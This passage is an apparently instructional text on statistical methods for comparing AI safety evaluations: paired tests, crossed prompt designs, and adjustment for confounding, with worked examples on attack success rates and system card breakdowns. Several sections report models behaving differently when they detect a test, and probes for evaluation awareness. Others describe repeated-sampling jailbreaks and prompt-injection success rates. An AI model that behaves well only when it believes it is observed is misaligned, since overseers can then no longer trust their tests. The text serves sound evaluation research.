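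### Changing awareness directly

Testers can better learn what awareness does by changing it and checking whether behavior changes. They can then compare all the responses from each condition, without selecting transcripts by what the model wrote.

The simplest method is to change the prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered their average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, across 35 models. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%. Perhaps any sentence that makes the request sound serious lowers compliance, whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

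Testers can also write the thought of being tested into the model's reasoning. Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning with no mention of testing, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and let the model continue. Compliance differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of remark raised compliance, so it supports only the claim that the wording has an effect.

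A third method, called steering, alters the model's internal activity while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a steering test that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. This would be expected if awareness of testing had been reducing misbehavior, but the features might also affect behavior directly.

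In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direct effect in one open-weight model. They suppressed the internal units that were most active when the model mentioned testing. Refusals fell even on questions where the model hadn't mentioned testing before or after the change. Fewer mentions of testing explained at most about a tenth of the total fall in refusals, and possibly none of it. About half came from the units' direct contribution to refusal. If steering makes a model less safe, that therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model had been behaving well because it noticed a test.

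Splitting transcripts by mentions after steering brings back the original problem, because steering also changes which transcripts contain a mention. Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge this in their comparison of different kinds of mention with and without steering. When they steered the model away from awareness, the number of prompts available for the comparison fell from 52 to 40.

### When the measure changes

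Two safety rates can also differ because they measure different things. If graders count partial help as harmful on medical prompts but only full instructions on legal ones, the two rates will differ even if the model behaves identically. Splitting the results to hold a third factor fixed doesn't solve this problem, which is separate from confounding. The graders need to apply the same rule to both sets of prompts.

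Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem for attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that testers achieve when they try to get around a model's safeguards. They argue that two such rates support a conclusion about safety if two conditions hold:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying quantities are worth comparing, even if testers could measure them perfectly.
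- **Measurement validity:** the reported rates are accurate measurements of those quantities.

To define the underlying quantity, testers have to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests they mean, and what resources and information the attacker has. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, which would be unfair even if the trial were larger.

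In one of their cases, researchers reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. For the new attack, they generated 392 responses to each request and used a second model to pick the most promising one for grading. For the older attack, they graded a single response. The number of attempts makes a huge difference. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each independent try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is

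1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

The new attack may still be better, but these two rates aren't enough to establish that. Comparing the attacks separately on medical, legal and cyber requests wouldn't help, because they would still get different numbers of attempts within each subject. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older attack 392 attempts as well.

They also tested the effect of repeating requests without any attack. They sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, at a setting that makes responses more varied. A grader judged at least one response harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study that tried the same requests once each on the same model had reported 31%.

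The second condition can fail even when the counting rule is the same. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly lead the model to break the policy it was meant to test. Graders may also make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

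### Objections to relying on a diagram

Some questions about a table aren't causal, and the back-door criterion doesn't cover them. Dong, Cai and Zhao object to Pearl's view that Simpson's paradox is causal by nature, which they find somewhat ad hoc. *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference* (2021) gives a simple example with colored chips in hats. Someone who wants to draw a blue chip should use the split figures if the chips are in separate hats and the pooled figures if they have been mixed together.

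An auditor can be in a similar position. Suppose the columns of the A/B table are chat and cyber prompts again, and the auditor has a pile of responses with no record of which kind of prompt each one answered. To find harmful responses quickly, the auditor should start with B's, because they are harmful more often overall, even though B is the safer model on each kind of prompt.

A more serious objection is that the diagram is an assumption. Analysts can't fully check it against data, and different diagrams can lead to opposite conclusions. Pearl describes a simulation with five factors in which each factor added to the analysis can reverse the result again. An analyst with a favorite model could stop adding factors at whichever point makes that model look best.

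Testers make causal assumptions even if they don't draw a diagram. Anyone who uses the pooled rates to choose a model is assuming that there are no open back-door paths, and anyone who uses the split rates is assuming that the factor isn't an effect of the model. A diagram lets other people see and criticize these assumptions. Testers should publish the diagram, then redraw any doubtful arrow and report whether the conclusion changes.

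In the table that opened this section, it is uncertain whether the model affects tool use. If the models decide when to use a tool, A is safer by 9.8 points. If the customer controls tool use through a setting, and that setting was the only other difference between the two sets of results, B is safer by 1 point without tools and 5 points with them.

AI testers can often resolve such a doubt more easily than doctors can, because they control the software. They can look up whether the model or the customer turns the tools on. They can also run every prompt through both models twice, once with tools and once without. That would be more reliable than using the original table, where B's 1% rate without tools comes only from the 100 prompts on which B chose not to use tools. Its rate on the other 900 with tools switched off could be quite different.

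## Holding a factor fixed through matched and crossed prompts

Running every prompt through both models, with tools on and then off, fixes the prompts and the tool setting by design, so there is no need to adjust for them afterwards. These experiments take three forms: running the same items under two conditions, rewriting an item to change one feature, and crossing two or more features to test every combination.

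### The same items under two conditions

Suppose testers want to know whether a wrapper, the wording placed around a request, makes a model less safe. They send the model 200 harmful requests twice, once plain and once after a sentence calling the situation hypothetical, and a grader labels all 400 responses. Both conditions use the same requests, so the requests' subject, language and difficulty can't explain a difference in the labels.

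| | Harmful answer with wrapper | Safe answer with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to plain request | 30 | 6 |
| Safe answer to plain request | 20 | 144 |

The model gives harmful answers to 36 of the 200 plain requests (18%) and 50 of the 200 wrapped ones (25%). The gap comes entirely from the 26 discordant pairs, whose two labels differ. The wrapper turned 20 safe answers harmful and 6 harmful answers safe, so the gap is (20 − 6) / 200, or 7 percentage points.

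McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant pairs. If the wrapper made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would then be

p = 2 × P(6 or fewer heads in 26 tosses) ≈ 0.009,

so chance is an unlikely explanation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this exact form to compare two models' handling of Yiddish. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation, in which b and c are the two discordant counts:

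χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (14 − 1)² / 26 = 6.5.

This gives a similar answer, p ≈ 0.011.

The test needs at least six discordant pairs to produce a result below the usual threshold of 0.05, because five pairs that all go the same way give p = 2 × (½)⁵ ≈ 0.06. A large gap can also be inconclusive. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models differed by 14.3 points on one set of German questions, but p was 0.39, which matches a split of only 8 to 4 of discordant pairs.

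*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four alternative framings, and used McNemar's test to compare each framing with the original. After correction for the number of tests, 21 of the 140 comparisons were significant when a language model graded the responses, but only one was significant when a keyword rule graded them. The largest rise in compliance was 30.1 points, for Qwen2 7B with a hypothetical framing.

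As a control, the researchers compared responses to 120 harmless prompts whose text was identical in each condition. Rates differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83, which is one prompt in 120. Responses probably vary less on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, so this control may understate the noise.

The paper also reports a larger matched test of 2,587 pairs on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Calling a task hypothetical instead of real lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), while ambiguous responses rose from 72.1% to 77.6%. The lower refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the framing made the model more harmful.

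### Why pairing reduces noise

Suppose the testers had sent 200 plain requests and a different 200 with the wrapper, and had found the same 18% and 25%. The standard error of the gap, the typical size of its random error, would be 4.1 points, and the gap could plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). With pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points. An unpaired test would need about 540 requests per condition to get a standard error that small.

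The difference comes from the last term in the formula for the variance of the gap, which is the square of its standard error:

variance of gap = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / n

= (0.1476 + 0.1875 − 0.2100) / 200 ≈ 0.0006.

The covariance is positive when requests that draw harmful answers in one condition also tend to draw them in the other. A paired test gives both conditions the same requests, so neither gets more of these risky ones by chance, as can happen in an unpaired test.

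Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, since models are likely to agree to some extent on which questions are hard. If both sets of scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by a proportion equal to their correlation. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, but the formula gives one half.)

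Matching individual questions reduces noise much more than matching by subject alone. In a comparison of six models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that grouping questions by category barely reduced the noise, because categories accounted for only about 6% of the remaining unexplained variance. Grouping by individual question lowered the standard error to 1.3 points, almost the same as in a direct paired test.

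Pairs also need to be independent. Ten rewrites of each of 20 requests aren't 200 independent pairs. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. A paired test on a single set of responses also can't show how much the result would vary if testers ran it again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeated runs to measure this variation.

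### Rewriting and crossing

A wrapper leaves the request intact, but testers often want to change the request itself, for example by changing a patient's gender or turning a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measured test awareness with 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair shared a task and matched in style, length and topic, but the wording of one suggested a test and the wording of the other suggested ordinary use.

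Even a small edit can change several things at once. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, the main edit changes both the patient's gender and first name. The audit therefore also makes each change separately. For example, a 59-year-old woman called Keisha becomes a man called Keisha in one version and a woman called Aaliyah in another. These versions help show which change matters, although a man called Keisha is also a more unusual patient.

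When two features usually occur together, testers can separate them with a crossed design. For example, test prompts tend to have a rigid benchmark format, while ordinary requests tend to be conversational, so a benchmark question and a chat message differ in both purpose and format. A two-by-two design adds a conversational test and an ordinary request in benchmark format. Testers can then vary either purpose or format while holding the other fixed. The number of combinations grows quickly with more features, since five subjects, four wrappers and three languages make 60.

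### Separating a test's purpose from its format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design to check probe results, a common form of evidence that models recognize tests. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "evaluation" or "deployment" from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Researchers had typically trained probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, so a probe could succeed by detecting format alone.

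Devbunova trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The ordinary requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked out the messages that would fit a benchmark template and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or structured problems.

One of two controls for obvious shortcuts matched the prompts by length. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chat messages, so Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew as many chat messages as benchmark questions from each band. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

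Devbunova also removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had added to some rewrites, for instance in a field marked "Answer:". The standard probe labeled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before this cleanup and 94–95% afterwards. The leaked answers had made the effect of format look smaller than it was.

The table shows the share of each group that the probes labeled as evaluation. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and chat messages. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label.

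| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free-form | First lines of dialogues from the MuTual reasoning test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, free-form | ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | Rewritten ShareGPT messages | 94.5% | 7.2% |

These figures come from one layer of the model, but the other layers gave similar results. The figures are strong evidence that the standard probe was detecting format. It labeled 0% of ordinary requests as evaluation, but 94.5% once the requests looked like benchmark questions. DeepSeek-V3's writing style doesn't explain the change, because the probe labeled almost none of the requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 only made them more formal.

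The evidence that the paired probe detects purpose is weaker. All its deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and none of its evaluation prompts did, so it may have learned to recognize the source. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only deployment prompts, so the probe could also have relied on signs of rewriting. It labeled none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, even though both are safety benchmarks. A better check would use evaluation and deployment prompts from sources that were not in the probe's training data.

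Devbunova acknowledges that the study covers one model and uses only linear probes, and that some of the datasets are stand-ins. For example, the first line of a MuTual dialogue may not look like a test. The results therefore show that the usual probes are poor evidence that models recognize tests, but they don't show whether models do recognize them.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also used Devbunova's prompts when it found a drop in models' own ability to recognize tests. It measures the chance that a model rates a random evaluation prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of 32 model runs scored 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed set. Some of that drop could come from the MuTual prompts.

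### The side effects of rewriting

When DeepSeek-V3 turned a chat message into a multiple-choice question, it also had to invent four possible answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that incidental changes of this kind are unavoidable. A feature such as gender has to appear in words, and changing the words also changes sentence patterns and word frequency. The edit is therefore a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with incidental ones. If different wordings of the same change have different effects, there is no single "effect of gender" to measure.

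A language model used to rewrite text also makes changes that weren't requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE* with reward models, which score responses for use in training. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that they no longer began with one. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the rise can't be attributed to the opening letter alone. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

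Reber and colleagues therefore compare the first rewrite with the second, not with the original. Both rewrites contain GPT-4o's incidental changes, so the effects of those changes should cancel out. This assumes that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of incidental change in both directions, and that those changes add a fixed amount to the score regardless of the feature being studied. The second assumption may fail for safety rates, because a slight rewording can make a model refuse a borderline request but have no effect on whether it refuses a blatantly harmful one.

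### Harmless rewording as a baseline

Yang and colleagues propose comparing each edit with a harmless rewording of the same prompt. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. They swapped all the gender terms in one version and had GPT-5.2 reword a sentence in another, changing about the same share of tokens (words or parts of words).

An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Without the rewording as a baseline, 14.9% would have looked like strong sensitivity to gender. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038).

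More extensive rewording can change a model's answers more often. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when GPT-5.2 reworded 5% of the tokens, and in 14% of cases when GPT-5.2 reworded 60%. If a heavy edit is compared with a light rewording, some of the difference may therefore come from the amount of text changed.

Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. They used 100 patient descriptions and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of two Llama 3.1 models, three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit and five measures of change. The edit had a larger effect than rewording in only 5 tests. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added colorful language, and none involved gender.

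Repeating the unchanged prompt would have been a weaker baseline than rewording it. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more variation than repeated sampling, but only 2 of those 14 also produced more variation than rewording on any measure. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop. The method can still detect large effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases.

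However, two prompt changes with the same flip rate can affect safety differently. In the wrapper example, 26 of 200 labels changed, a flip rate of 13%, and the harmful rate rose by 7 percentage points. Harmless rewording could also change 26 labels, with 13 becoming harmful and 13 becoming safe, which would leave the harmful rate unchanged. Testers looking for bias or reduced safety therefore need to compare the direction of the changes as well as their number.

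Yang and colleagues used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses to examine which way the subject's gender shifted Qwen3 32B's guesses about the profession. Changing the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of the guesses than rewording did. Yet making the subject female lowered the model's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by nearly 40% on average. This shift was statistically clear but seldom changed the final answer, because the model was usually very confident.

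Their result on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, is harder to interpret. Changing the person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average in Llama 3.1 70B, nearly tripling the odds. None of the 14 demographic changes they tried exceeded the rewording baseline, but the tests didn't check whether a change consistently favored one group, so they can't rule out a consistent shift that is no larger than the scattered changes from rewording.

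Yang and colleagues also caution that rewording a medical description can subtly change its meaning. Such changes would raise the baseline and make real effects harder to detect. The medical datasets are small too, so an edit may have an effect even if the measured change doesn't exceed the baseline.

### Checking a rewritten set

Testers first need to check that each rewrite keeps the original prompt's meaning. If rewriting makes a harmful request vaguer, the model may answer only because the request is no longer dangerous. Human readers can compare the versions, ideally without knowing what result the testers expect.

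Testers should also report how many rewrites they discard, since the remaining items may be unusual. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) kept a pair only if both rewrites preserved the word marking a demographic group. This filter rejected most rewrites and left 208 pairs. The measured separation between groups in these more natural sentences was roughly half that in the fixed templates they came from, so results from templates may overstate an effect.

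Leaked answers are easier to find because testers can search for completed answer fields, worked solutions and hints about the correct label. They should search before looking at the results. Devbunova's cleanup changed the probe's labels by at least 24 percentage points, and a tester who liked the first result might not have looked for leaks.

Length needs checking in every group. Devbunova matched the benchmark questions with the chat messages, but the rewritten messages were still slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter. When rewording serves as a baseline, it should also change as much text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues came within half a percentage point of their target for 196 of 200 gender edits, but for only 43 of the 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens. In the other 153, the rewording changed too little, which may have slightly exaggerated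 the effect of colorful language.

Testers can control for traces of the rewriting model by passing every version through it, including the versions whose feature should stay the same. They also need to measure background variation by running some unchanged prompts more than once, using the same software as in the main test. *EQUITRIAGE* measured this variation through one online service but ran its main test of Gemini 3 Flash through another, so its estimate is only approximate.

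## Adjusting for a factor after the data are collected

Testers can't match prompts across models in a usage log, because users wrote the requests and a router or a customer chose the model. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that balances quality against cost by sending harder requests to a larger model. If a developer compares the average results in the log, the larger model may look worse only because it got the harder requests. The developer needs to know how each model would have done on every request.

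The table for the invented models A and B could come from such a log. Suppose A is the smaller model, B is the larger one, and the router sent 90% of the chat prompts to A and 90% of the cyber prompts to B. Overall, B gave harmful answers to 13.6% of its requests and A to 3.8%, although B had the lower rate on each kind of prompt.

Logs can also mislead developers about which prompts work best. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hard tasks may both lower scores and lead users to try more complex prompts. A model trained on these logs might wrongly learn that complex prompts cause low scores.

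Analysts commonly use four methods to adjust for a recorded factor: standardisation, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, inverse-probability weighting and regression. All four assume that, within each stratum, the choice of model was unrelated to how risky the request was. They also require data on both models in every stratum, or a further assumption to make up for the missing data.

### Standardisation and the choice of weights

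Standardisation averages each model's stratum rates with the same weights, which add up to 1:

standardised rate = (w₁ × rate in stratum 1) + (w₂ × rate in stratum 2) + …

A pooled rate is also a weighted average, but its weights are the shares of prompts that each model happened to receive. The table shows the standardised rates of harmful answers for three possible mixes.

| Share of chat prompts | Model A | Model B | Difference (points) |
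|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 13.6% | 4.6 |

B is safer in every row, as it must be when the contexts are weighted the same way for both models, but the size of its advantage depends on the mix. No row is more correct than the others, because each applies to a different deployment. A company whose customers mostly chat should use the first row, and a security firm might use the last.

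An operator who wants to change the routing also has to choose which mix of requests to use as weights. If A's current requests went to B instead, the right weights would be A's mix, which is 90% chat, and the harmful rate on those requests should fall from 3.8% to 2.4%. If B's requests went to A, the right weights would be B's mix, and the rate should rise from 13.6% to 18.2%.

Weights can reflect severity as well as traffic. A regulator who considers a harmful cyber answer much worse than a harmful chat answer could give cyber prompts more weight than their share of traffic. The result would be an index of harm rather than the rate of harmful answers observed in use.

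Standardisation doesn't assume that the difference between the models is the same in each stratum. But if each model is safer in some strata, the weights can determine which one has the better standardised rate, so analysts should choose the weights before they see the rates.

### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way of combining strata into a single odds ratio in 1959, for studies of disease. In each stratum, let hA and sA be the numbers of harmful and safe answers from A, hB and sB the same numbers for B, and n the total. The formula adds up a product for each stratum (Σ means "the sum over all strata"):

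odds ratio of B to A = Σ(hB × sA / n) / Σ(hA × sB / n)

For the chat and cyber prompts this gives

(1 × 882 / 1,000 + 135 × 80 / 1,000) / (18 × 99 / 1,000 + 20 × 765 / 1,000) = 11.682 / 17.082 ≈ 0.68.

In the pooled figures, B's odds of a harmful answer are 3.98 times A's. After adjustment, they are 0.68 times A's, or about a third lower.

The method assumes that the odds ratio is the same in every stratum. In the table it is 0.49 for chat prompts and 0.71 for cyber prompts, and the combined figure of 0.68 is a weighted average of the two. The formula calculates the weights from the data, and about 90% of the weight goes to cyber prompts because they drew most of the harmful answers. The combined figure is therefore a poor guide for a company that mainly offers chat, unless the true odds ratios are similar. We can't tell from these data whether they are, because B gave only one harmful answer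 to a chat prompt.

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio still works when there are many strata with only a few cases each. In the matched wrapper experiment, each request was its own stratum with two responses, one plain and one wrapped. The formula then reduces to the ratio between the two kinds of discordant pairs, 20 / 6 ≈ 3.3, and the test that usually accompanies it reduces to McNemar's test.

### Inverse-probability weighting and regression

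Inverse-probability weighting gives a response more weight if its request was unlikely to reach the model that answered it. If N is the number of requests in the log, then

A's rate = (1 / N) × Σ 1 / P(A | stratum),

where the sum covers A's harmful answers and P(A | stratum) is the probability that the router sends a request in that stratum to A. This probability is 0.9 for chat prompts and 0.1 for cyber prompts, so each of A's harmful chat answers counts as about 1.1 and each of its harmful cyber answers as 10. The results are:

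A: (18 / 0.9 + 20 / 0.1) / 2,000 = 11%

B: (1 / 0.1 + 135 / 0.9) / 2,000 = 8%

These match the standardised rates for an even mix, because the log contains 1,000 prompts of each kind.

The method assumes the probabilities are right. It is especially useful if the router records them, since the analyst then doesn't have to work out how risky each kind of request is. It can also correct for missing labels. Frauen and colleagues note that annotators may be less likely to rate especially difficult or long examples. If annotators label every easy example but only one in five hard ones, each labeled hard example can count as five. This works as long as the skipped hard examples resemble the labeled ones.

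Regression replaces the separate strata with an equation. A simple version for the table is

log odds of a harmful answer = α + β × (1 if the model is B) + γ × (1 if it is a cyber prompt).

The analyst chooses α, β and γ to fit the data as well as possible. For the 2,000 responses, the resulting odds ratio of B to A (e to the power of β) is about 0.69. To get rates, the analyst uses the equation to predict how each model would do on each prompt, then averages the predictions over the chosen mix. For an even mix, the predicted rates are 11.2% for A and 8.2% for B.

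Regression can handle subject, language, request length and other factors together, even when separate strata for every combination would be nearly empty, but it relies on the equation having the right shape. In the equation above, switching to B multiplies the odds by the same number for chat and cyber prompts. An analyst can let this number differ between them by adding a term for the combination of B and cyber. If risk rises sharply only for the hardest requests, treating the effect of difficulty as a straight line will leave some confounding.

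For logs in which the context includes raw text and conversation history, Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning. The analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the context and another to predict which model the router chose, then uses what these predictions leave unexplained to estimate the effect of the router's choice on the outcome. The analyst doesn't have to assume a simple equation for how the context affects either one, but the method can't correct for information that the router used and the log lacks. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough.

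Double machine learning can also weight strata in a way that is easy to miss. In its simplest form, it gives a stratum that the router split evenly between two models about 25 times the weight of an equally large stratum split 99 to 1. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the kinds of requests that the router split fairly evenly, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

### Odds ratios that change without confounding

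An odds ratio can change after adjustment even when there was no confounding. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, one model gave harmful answers to 50% of the easy prompts and 90% of the hard ones, and the other to 10% and 50%. The odds ratio was 9 for each kind of prompt but 5.4 after pooling, while the difference between the rates was 40 percentage points in all three comparisons.

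The odds ratio falls because odds don't average the way rates do. G's odds are 1 on easy prompts and 9 on hard ones, while its pooled rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.3. H's odds are 0.11 and 1, and its pooled odds are 0.43. The ratio of G's odds to H's is therefore 9 on each type of prompt but about 5.4 when the prompts are pooled. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible for this reason.

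Pooling matched data can change the odds ratio substantially. In the wrapper experiment, the odds ratio was 3.3 when each request was its own stratum, but the pooled rates of 25% and 18% give an odds ratio of only 1.5. Confounding can't explain the change, because the requests were matched, and the difference in rates is 7 points with or without stratification.

A change in the odds ratio therefore doesn't prove confounding, and a stable odds ratio doesn't rule it out. Suppose half of G's prompts are still hard but only 26% of H's are. H's pooled rate falls to 20.4%, and the pooled odds ratio is about 9, the same as in each stratum. Yet the pooled difference is almost 50 points instead of 40.

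For models A and B, non-collapsibility matters little because most of the harm rates are low. The standardised rates of 11% and 8% give an odds ratio of 0.70, close to the Mantel–Haenszel estimate of 0.68, so nearly all of the drop from 3.98 comes from removing confounding. Analysts can avoid the problem by reporting standardised rates and their difference alongside any odds ratio.

### Breakdowns in system cards

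Readers of a safety report could do this kind of weighting if developers published the rate and the number of test cases for each stratum. To estimate a rate for actual use, readers would also need traffic weights, the share of real requests in each stratum. System cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, provide some of this information.

Anthropic (2026) summarizes its cards on its Transparency Hub. The summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 separates use through the API, which lets developers build Claude into their own products, from use on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt. On the political test, which covers 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other viewpoints less often than Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4% against 45.7%) but more often on claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%).

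Which model does this more often overall depends on the traffic. If s is the share of political requests that come through the API, the change from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 is

−4.3 × s + 7.3 × (1 − s) points.

The change is positive when s is below about 63% and negative above that. The summary doesn't give the share.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports mixed changes. In longer conversations, the model improved on Opus 5 in handling biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly on illegal substances. The card describes overall performance as broadly comparable to Opus 5. Customers who run a surveillance product or a biology service could reasonably disagree, because performance changed in their areas.

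Some summaries on the Transparency Hub include counts. Attackers who tried to take control of Claude Fable 5.1 while it used a computer succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts, compared with 5 for Opus 5, and Anthropic treats the difference as noise. But the Opus 5.5 summary lists harmless rates of 95.64% for Opus 5.5 and 96.89% for Opus 5 on API requests about disordered eating, and it doesn't include the number of requests. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether the gap might be due to chance.

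OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks safety results down by category. The test conversations represent difficult examples from real use, chosen around cases that OpenAI's existing models weren't handling well. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Weighting the categories by their share of traffic wouldn't fix this, because the prompts within each category are also unusually difficult. The selection may also favor Astra, since prompts that were hard for older models may be easier for a new model with different weaknesses.

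According to OpenAI, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across all the safety evaluations. If it did at least as well in every category, no choice of category weights could put Sol ahead, but the weights would still affect the size of Astra's lead. The card also gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Readers can use these intervals to estimate the number of test cases. For example, a rate of 90% with a margin of 2 points either way would imply about 860 independent cases.

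OpenAI also ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol did. The weights come from the actual work of OpenAI's own staff, but a hospital or a bank would have a different mix of tasks.

### Strata with only one model

The Transparency Hub also has an example of a missing stratum. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The overall figure was 7.1%. If this is a weighted average of the three, screen tasks have a weight of between 15% and 29%. A company that uses the model only for screen tasks faces more than three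 times the risk given by the overall figure.

Anthropic's chart for this benchmark also covers Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, but these models didn't do the screen tasks. A fair comparison would leave those tasks out for Haiku too, which would lower its overall figure to somewhere between 0.2% and 4.0%. But that comparison wouldn't measure how safely the models operate a computer.

Statisticians call this problem a lack of overlap. The four methods handle it differently, and how they handle it is not always visible. Suppose the router log for A and B also contains 500 biology requests, all sent to B, and B gave harmful answers to 200 of them (40%).

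- **Standardisation:** The calculation stops, because A has no rate for biology.
- **Mantel–Haenszel:** Both products for biology are zero, so the odds ratio stays at 0.68 and covers only chat and cyber prompts.
- **Inverse-probability weighting:** With N raised to 2,500, A's rate falls to 8.8% and B's rises to 14.4%. The formula treats A as if it had answered every biology request safely.
- **Regression:** The equation assumes that the odds ratio of 0.69 also holds for biology, and predicts a harmful rate of 49% for A, which never answered a biology request.

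Analysts can instead report the range of possible results. Suppose a deployment will have 60% chat, 35% cyber and 5% biology requests. B's rate would be 7.9%. A's would be between 8.2%, if it answered none of the biology requests harmfully, and 13.2%, if it answered all of them harmfully, so B is safer either way. If biology made up 10% of requests and chat 55%, B's rate would be 9.8% and A's would be between 8.1% and 18.1%, so analysts couldn't tell from the log which model is safer. Statisticians call this approach partial identification, and Frauen and colleagues suggest exploring it for routing data.

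Overlap can also be too small to help much. A answered only 100 of the 1,000 cyber prompts, so its standardised rate depends heavily on those 100. With equal weights, the 3-point difference between A and B has a standard error of 2.2 points and could plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16). If each model had received 500 prompts of each kind, the standard error would have been 1.3 points, and chance would have been an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.02).

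### Confounding inside a stratum

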